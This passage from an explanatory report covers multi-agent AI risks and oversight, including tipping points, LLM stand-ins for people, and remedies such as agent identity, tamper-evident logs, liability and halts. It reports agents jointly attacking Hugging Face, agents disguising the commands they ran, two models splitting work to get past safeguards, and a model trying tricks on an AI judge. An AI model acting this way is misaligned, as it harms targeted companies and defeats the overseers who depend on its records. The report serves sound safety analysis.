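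| Fraction left after each step | Steps until half the disturbance is gone | Spread of fluctuations, compared with the disturbances causing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | About 7 | 2.3 times |
| 0.99 | About 69 | 7.1 times |

An observer would see larger fluctuations, and each measurement would be more similar to the one before it. This method doesn't require knowing the members' rules. It also works best where forecasts based on those rules are least accurate, because the same thing causes the slow recovery and the growth of small errors.

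False alarms are a serious problem, however. Fluctuations also grow when outside disturbances get larger, as in a week with a lot of news. When tipping is rare, even a good signal can produce mostly false alarms. If a system tips in one week out of 200, and the signal detects 90% of these cases but also goes off in 5% of ordinary weeks, only about one alarm in 12 is correct.

Slowing recovery also gives no warning of some changes, because it appears only when a network approaches a tipping point gradually. If an operator adds a large committed minority to a population all at once, recovery does not slow beforehand. In Granovetter's crowd, replacing one person decides whether there is a riot, and the crowd is calm until then. A single large sell order can also disrupt a market without this warning.

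With AI agents, the operator could test recovery more actively by copying the population, briefly adding a few committed agents to the copy, then removing them and timing how long the others take to return to their usual word. This would distinguish slow recovery from a week of noisy data, but it still couldn't predict a future shock.

### Simulated people

Many networks also contain people. Researchers can't measure a person's responses a thousand times, so they have tried using language models as stand-ins. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared such stand-ins with the hundreds of people in an earlier experiment who played a cooperation game with their neighbours on a network.

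For each neighbour, a player who cooperated earned 7 if the neighbour also cooperated and nothing otherwise. A player who defected earned 10 from a cooperator and nothing from another defector. The researchers called the two choices green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game. They tried nine open models, whose behaviour varied widely, and continued with a version of Llama 4 whose level of cooperation was closest to the people's.

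As in the human experiment, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. But individual agents did not behave like individual people. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%. The agents also varied less, with a standard deviation between individuals of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. On the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, whereas people became more likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but did not correct how agents responded to their neighbours.

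The match at group level is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had picked the model that matched best. The match may also fail when conditions change. For example, if a platform wanted to predict how people would respond to seeing more cooperative neighbours, agents that respond in the wrong direction could give the wrong answer even though they had reproduced the old average. Simulated people are more useful for finding possibilities to test on real people than for replacing those tests.

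### Averages, tipping points and single events

Averages over many cases are the easiest to forecast. In an earlier study of Twitter that Martin and colleagues describe, a model's average prediction matched the average size of cascades with an *R*² of 0.98, but its *R*² for single cascades was only 0.34. Zou's formula similarly predicted the share of groups that would keep their majority, lose it or switch sides to within three to five percentage points on average, but could not reliably predict which groups would do so. A large, well-mixed population can itself behave like an average, which is why Flint's naming games became more predictable as they grew.

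A forecast of a tipping point should give a range. In the invented cascade, a sampling error of three percentage points either way in the 80% figure puts the tipping point between 11.7% and 13.2% of agents. An operator can conclude that 5% is safe and 20% is not, provided the agents behave as they did in the measurements. Within the range, the forecast should be that either a third of the agents or nearly all of them will share the post, rather than an average of the two, which almost never happens.

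For a single event, such as whether a particular post will spread tomorrow, one can usually give only a probability. The forecast improves once the event has begun, because posts and films that do well early tend to keep doing well. Itkin found something similar in conversations among agents running Qwen, where a very simple model fitted to the first three rounds beat a more elaborate one that included the network. But waiting for the event to begin leaves less time to act, and a group like the one on the July message board can form within hours.

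## Why is a network harder to oversee than a single system, and what helps?

Whoever runs a single AI system can test it, read its records and switch it off. In a network, agents that each passed their tests can do harm together, the records belong to several companies, and there may be nobody who can switch everything off. Each difficulty has at least a partial remedy, but most remedies are still proposals, and all have drawbacks.

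Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from them. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict when agents with different goals do. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as between sellers. Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in this table are cases from earlier sections:

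| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Groups of four fail to combine scattered facts |
| Network effects | A small change in members or connections changes the whole group's behaviour | A few committed agents at hubs overturn a settled word |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Simulated users copy selfish strategies that score well |
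| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to one another feed on themselves | Two booksellers' programs push a price to $23 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on one another's promises | A July agent promises to run a risky experiment, then stalls |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that its members lack | Scripts send alerts after the agents that wrote them have stopped |
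| Multi-agent security | Having many agents creates new ways to attack | One operator's accounts pose as independent people |

When the taxonomy came out in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* noted that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Several have since appeared on the July 2026 message board. The taxonomy doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so it is more useful as a checklist for testing than as a ranking of dangers.

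### Tests that cover only one agent

An agent can make a group fail without doing anything a safety test would catch. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned, recounts a public experiment in which several agents shared a set of files. One agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The rest of the group took this as evidence that a real list had been damaged and put all their effort into recovering it, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

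Gradient Institute recommends fixed formats for handing over work, which in this case could have required a count of the entries in the file. It also suggests mixing different models and saving states so that a group can return to an earlier one. Fixed formats make agents less flexible, though, and different models often make the same errors.

Agents can also get past safeguards when one has the capability a task requires and another lacks the safeguards that would block it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, and a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards had been disabled. Each model alone succeeded in generating vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but splitting the work between them raised the success rate to 43%. Both models are now old, but any user with access to a capable model with safeguards and another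 model without them can divide work in the same way.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. That conclusion is too strong for agents simple enough that researchers can measure how they respond to every input, but developers have to test the group itself when its agents have long memories or use many tools.

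Such a test should vary the number of agents, the network and the mixture of models, because all three can change the outcome. Suppose a company tests groups of 6, 24, 100 and 1,000 agents on four networks. It uses each of four models alone and every pair of them in equal parts, and runs each combination 20 times. This takes 3,200 runs with about 900,000 agents in total. If each agent makes 30 decisions, the company needs about 27 million model calls, nearly 90% of them for the groups of 1,000. The company could reasonably run the smaller groups with real agents and, where possible, simulate the largest from measured responses.

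Even this programme would miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 14% of runs, testers who do 20 runs will miss it about one time in 20. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers therefore also need to try to provoke failures, for example by putting the least reliable model at a hub.

A Gradient Institute report recommends moving in stages from controlled simulations to monitored pilots, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A pilot can reveal conditions that the simulation left out, but only if it includes the agents that the product will meet in use, many of which belong to competitors. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers may be reluctant to share unreleased models for joint tests, and suggest that governments could help through their AI safety institutes. They also recommend public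 records of which products depend on which models. Such records would at least show where one faulty model could affect many services.

### Records that no one person can see

The July investigation shows how hard it is to reconstruct what a group did, even when one company ran all the agents and kept most of the records. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the money went on experiments. They could still reconstruct only part of what happened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

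Hugging Face, the company under attack, had a different part of the evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

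Agent identifiers could make it easier to connect an action with the people responsible for it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a system that would work as follows:

1. Each agent has a secret digital key and a matching public one, which anyone can look up under the agent's identifier.
2. The agent signs its messages with the secret key, and recipients check the signature with the public one.
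3. A marketplace signs a statement about the agent, such as that it has completed its past sales, and the agent keeps this as a credential.
4. A new buyer checks the marketplace's signature and decides whether to trust that marketplace.

A signature shows which key signed a message, not whether the message is honest. One operator can also create many identities, in what is called a Sybil attack. If four false identities all endorse one another, they produce 12 endorsements, and a hundred produce 9,900. Gradient Institute therefore recommends tying every agent's identity to its owner, so that a reputation system can recognise endorsements that come from the same owner. This would also make it easier to spot a committed minority assembled by one operator.

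Identifiers reduce privacy, because a system needs proof that each owner is a different human being to stop one person from registering as many. The methods that Tomašev and colleagues discuss include scanning people's irises and having people who are already verified vouch for others. Identifiers also do little against an agent that hides its identity, as one breaking into a company's systems presumably would. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but that would also block harmless ones.

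Shared logs have a similar limit, because making a log tamper-evident doesn't guarantee that its entries were true in the first place. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change all the later ones. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the July transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. The disguises were small in scale, but even a perfectly secure log would have preserved them. It helps to compare records from both ends of an interaction, since an agent that falsifies its own transcript may not be able to change the records of the service it contacted.

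Incident reports could bring these records together. According to The Decoder, METR (Wijk and Cotra's organisation) has proposed that companies log all serious misbehaviour by agents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. The researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in May 2026, so companies would have to choose which to examine closely.

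Such investigations currently depend on a company's invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A legal duty to report serious incidents would make investigators less dependent on a company's goodwill, but companies might then keep fewer records of minor incidents.

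### Harm without an obvious culprit

Suppose three companies' agents together cause $1 million of damage, although each agent followed reasonable instructions and did nothing unusual. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on someone failing to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. Courts have decided few cases about what people should expect of AI agents.

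If several companies are liable, the established rule of joint and several liability lets the injured person recover the full $1 million from any one of the three, without working out each agent's share of the blame. That company can then seek contributions from the others. But this helps only once a court has found the companies liable, which is difficult when each of them acted reasonably.

It may also be unclear which kind of fault to look for. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm by an agent, including a defective model, bad input, a malicious user and an attack by another agent. Another is misalignment that arises from the interaction itself, for which no one is obviously responsible. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists other obstacles to dealing with collusion among agents: outcomes can be hard to attribute to particular agents, agents' identities can change, and harmful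 collusion can look like useful cooperation.

The usual remedies against human cartels also work less well against pricing programs. Competition authorities offer leniency to the first company that confesses, which relies on people knowing that they made a secret agreement. If the programs learn to keep prices high without an agreement, their owners may have nothing to confess.

A law can make companies liable without fault, so that courts don't have to decide whether they took reasonable care. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 does this for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In judging whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so a company can't simply argue that its agent worked well alone. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not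 purely financial losses such as high prices. Stricter liability might also lead companies to stop their agents from dealing with outsiders, even when this would be useful.

Another approach is for organisations whose agents share an environment to settle their duties before anything goes wrong. Gradient Institute suggests that they agree on testing, monitoring and how to resolve disputes. It compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two national regulators involved work within a common framework. The comparison is encouraging, but someone who deploys an agent on the open internet usually doesn't have to identify themselves or follow such rules first, as an airline must before it can fly.

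### What official bodies have asked for

Official guidance has begun to mention interacting agents, but few binding rules cover them. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, summarises scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy.

The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and "multi-agent stability". It also discusses the rules in the US, the EU, China and Singapore, and concludes that ways of governing agents are only beginning to emerge and that practice for groups of agents is less mature than for some other risks. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed as individuals, so the principles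 don't bind their companies.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Its code of practice, published in 2025, lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can create such risks. But these duties apply to each provider separately, and none requires two companies to test their models together.

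The US has binding rules, including price bands and trading halts, for one kind of interacting program, the trading algorithm. These rules don't apply to agents that negotiate purchases, write code or share a website. After the July incident, Cotra called for rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly", according to Axios. Without such rules, a developer that spends months on group tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

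### Events that move too fast for people

The July board carried more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. If one person could read and understand two a minute, keeping up would have taken five people reading day and night. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that large swarms should therefore be outlawed.

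The warning about supervision is fair, but a ban would be hard to define and would rule out useful applications as well as harmful ones. Davenport notes, for example, that OpenAI had recently put about 10,000 agents to work on a single problem. Counting each owner's agents separately could also miss the real danger, because a hundred people with nine agents each can still create a network of 900.

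Slowing agents down is a milder remedy. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each time the agents react to one another, people take a time *T* to respond, and the agents react once every *τ*, then before anyone steps in it grows by a factor of

*g*^(*T*/*τ*)

The two booksellers' prices grew by 27% with each round of repricing. If an owner needs an hour to notice and respond, the price rises by 27% in that time at one round an hour, roughly quadruples at one every ten minutes, and rises about 1.6 million-fold at one a minute. A minimum time between reactions can therefore prevent far more damage than faster staff could. However, it also delays harmless transactions, and agents not subject to the limit can take business from those that are.

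Where slowing is not enough, Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated overseers would watch for fraud, manipulation and signs of wider trouble. A separate automated system would suspend suspicious accounts or transactions and collect evidence, and people would decide only the most difficult or important cases. Automated oversight can keep up with the agents, but an overseer that runs on a similar model may miss the same problems they do.

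Agents may also try to influence an automated judge. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried such a trick in 4% of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, and never when told that people would. Because the model was old and its training had supplied the idea, the 4% figure doesn't estimate the rate for current agents. But the experiment shows that replacing human judges with AI can itself change what agents do.

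The authority to halt agents depends on where they meet. Gradient Institute distinguishes three situations, which have different consequences for a halt:

| Where the agents meet | Who can halt them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | The organisation | It may notice too late |
| In an environment that several organisations share under an agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Members' interests may conflict |
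| On the open internet | Each owner, but only for its own agents | Nobody can halt the whole network |

In a shared environment, the agreement could include circuit breakers that respond to signs such as synchronised price changes. Attackers could misuse these, because a false alarm could shut down a competitor's business. As a compromise, any member could trigger a pause of a few minutes, but a longer one would need approval from a neutral body. Across borders, governments would have to agree on that body in advance, because a group that grows as fast as the July board did leaves no time to negotiate.

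Even a justified halt can do damage, because an agent may have paid for something it has not yet received or moved only half of a company's files. Halts are safer when agents work in steps that other software can complete or undo, but some actions cannot be undone. Hammond and colleagues add that owners of openly available agents can keep running them after the developer has withdrawn them.

### A separate economy for agents

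One could limit how far a failure can spread instead of relying on a halt. Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and "permeability" for how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. If agents use ordinary money and marketplaces, the boundary is fully permeable, and a crash among agents affects everyone. The researchers expect agents to trade this way unless somebody deliberately designs an alternative.

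In one such alternative, agents would trade in their own currency, and regulators would supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold credits worth $100 million, but the exchange converts at most $1 million a day. If a faulty program wipes out half the credits' value overnight, their owners lose $50 million on paper, but they can convert only $1 million on the first day. This gives people time to find the fault before the losses spread to other markets. The limit would also prevent honest owners from withdrawing money they need.

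A separate currency could also stop richer users from automatically winning when agents bid for scarce resources such as computing time, if every user's agent received the same number of credits. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

The boundary is difficult to maintain because a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents eventually have to buy real goods and deal with real people. No single company controls how permeable the boundary is. Each company gains by letting its own agents deal directly with the outside, and if enough of them do so, the protection disappears. A separate currency may limit financial contagion, but it doesn't stop information from spreading. It wouldn't have prevented an event like July's, because those agents cooperated without using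 money. The scheme is also untested.

### Interventions with side effects

*Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021) argues that the study of collective behaviour should become a "crisis discipline", as medicine and conservation science have, to give policymakers advice they can act on. The paper is about social media and human society and predates language-model agents, but it warns that disturbed complex systems in general tend to show "finite resilience followed by catastrophic, sudden, and often irreversible changes" (quoted in University of Washington, 2021).

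This is a reason both to intervene and to be careful. Two critics called for an immediate reduction in the scale of social networks. In *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) answered that rapid shocks are a standard cause of cascading failure, but that people must still act without delay, even without fully understanding the system. Earlier cases support the caution. Some of the price bands on US exchanges caused needless trading halts, and bots in the colouring game created new clashes when they acted randomly too often.

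Undoing a change to a network may not undo its effects, so making changes small and reversible is not a complete remedy. Suppose an operator adds committed agents to a naming game to move the population from one word to another, then dislikes the result and removes them. If agreement on the new word is stable, the population will keep using it, because by then its members remember no other word.

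A trial on part of a network can also mislead. If a platform slows down 5% of its agents at random, those agents still interact with the fast ones, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if every agent were slow. A better trial divides the network into groups that rarely interact and slows down every agent in half of the groups. This gives a fairer comparison but less data, since 10,000 agents in 20 groups provide only 20 largely independent results. The platform should also decide beforehand which results would end the trial, because people may otherwise explain away early signs of trouble.

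### Would better agents be enough?

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that agents that are each aligned with human values are not necessarily aligned as a group. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next time, fewer captains will have reason to turn back. Bariach and Law agree that training safe agents is essential, but want equal effort put into the rules and incentives of the places where agents meet.

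The opposing view is that good enough agents would refuse to take part in harmful group projects or would report them. A commenter in the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that no group dynamic caused the attack on Hugging Face, because every agent in it cared more about reaching its goal than about breaking the law or doing damage. Cotra, quoted in Axios, similarly calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, since more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. She thinks a large part of the answer is to train models that don't want to cheat.

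The July evidence mostly supports this view, because most agents seem to have joined the attack for aims they already had. The group also mattered, because it supplied tools and news that most members would not have had alone. But if the agents had been unwilling to attack another company, the same message board would probably not have led to an attack.

The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests another way the group may have mattered. Language models can change what they identify with during a conversation, so messages from the board might have led agents to think of themselves as members of a swarm and act accordingly. This is still a hypothesis, which researchers could test by giving copies of one agent the same tools and information, varying only whether the messages use the language of a collective, and counting how many copies join an out-of-scope project.

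Better agents could be especially valuable if they report problems, because one report may be enough. If each of the 700 or so agents in the attack had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a person, the probability of at least one alert would have been

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Even if each agent's chance had been only 0.1%, the chance of at least one doing so would have been about 50%. By contrast, a few refusals would not have stopped the attack, because if 1% of the 700 agents had refused, the other 693 would still have carried it out.

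This calculation is optimistic because copies of one model are not independent. If they all judge the situation alike, they may all stay silent, as they did. Reporting also needs a channel that somebody watches. Among 30,000 agents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 30 mistaken reports, and staff who receive that many may overlook a real one.

Looking beyond single agents matters most when no agent does anything it could recognise as wrong. The GPT-4 sellers and the language-model drivers, for example, had received no harmful request that they could refuse. Developers could train sellers to avoid high prices, but they would first have to test the sellers as a group to discover that high prices emerge.

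The fishing-boat argument also has some support. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, group-minded programs were rarer in larger groups. This suggests that training alone may not preserve good behaviour when users can switch to a more selfish agent. It doesn't show that good behaviour must lose out, because nothing in the simulations punished selfishness.

Improving the model is probably still the most effective remedy for harm that an agent can recognise, such as breaking into a company, because a developer can change every future copy at once. It helps much less with problems involving prices, traffic or shared resources, and not at all with agents that other people have built to ignore the rules. In those cases, somebody has to set and enforce limits on the network itself.
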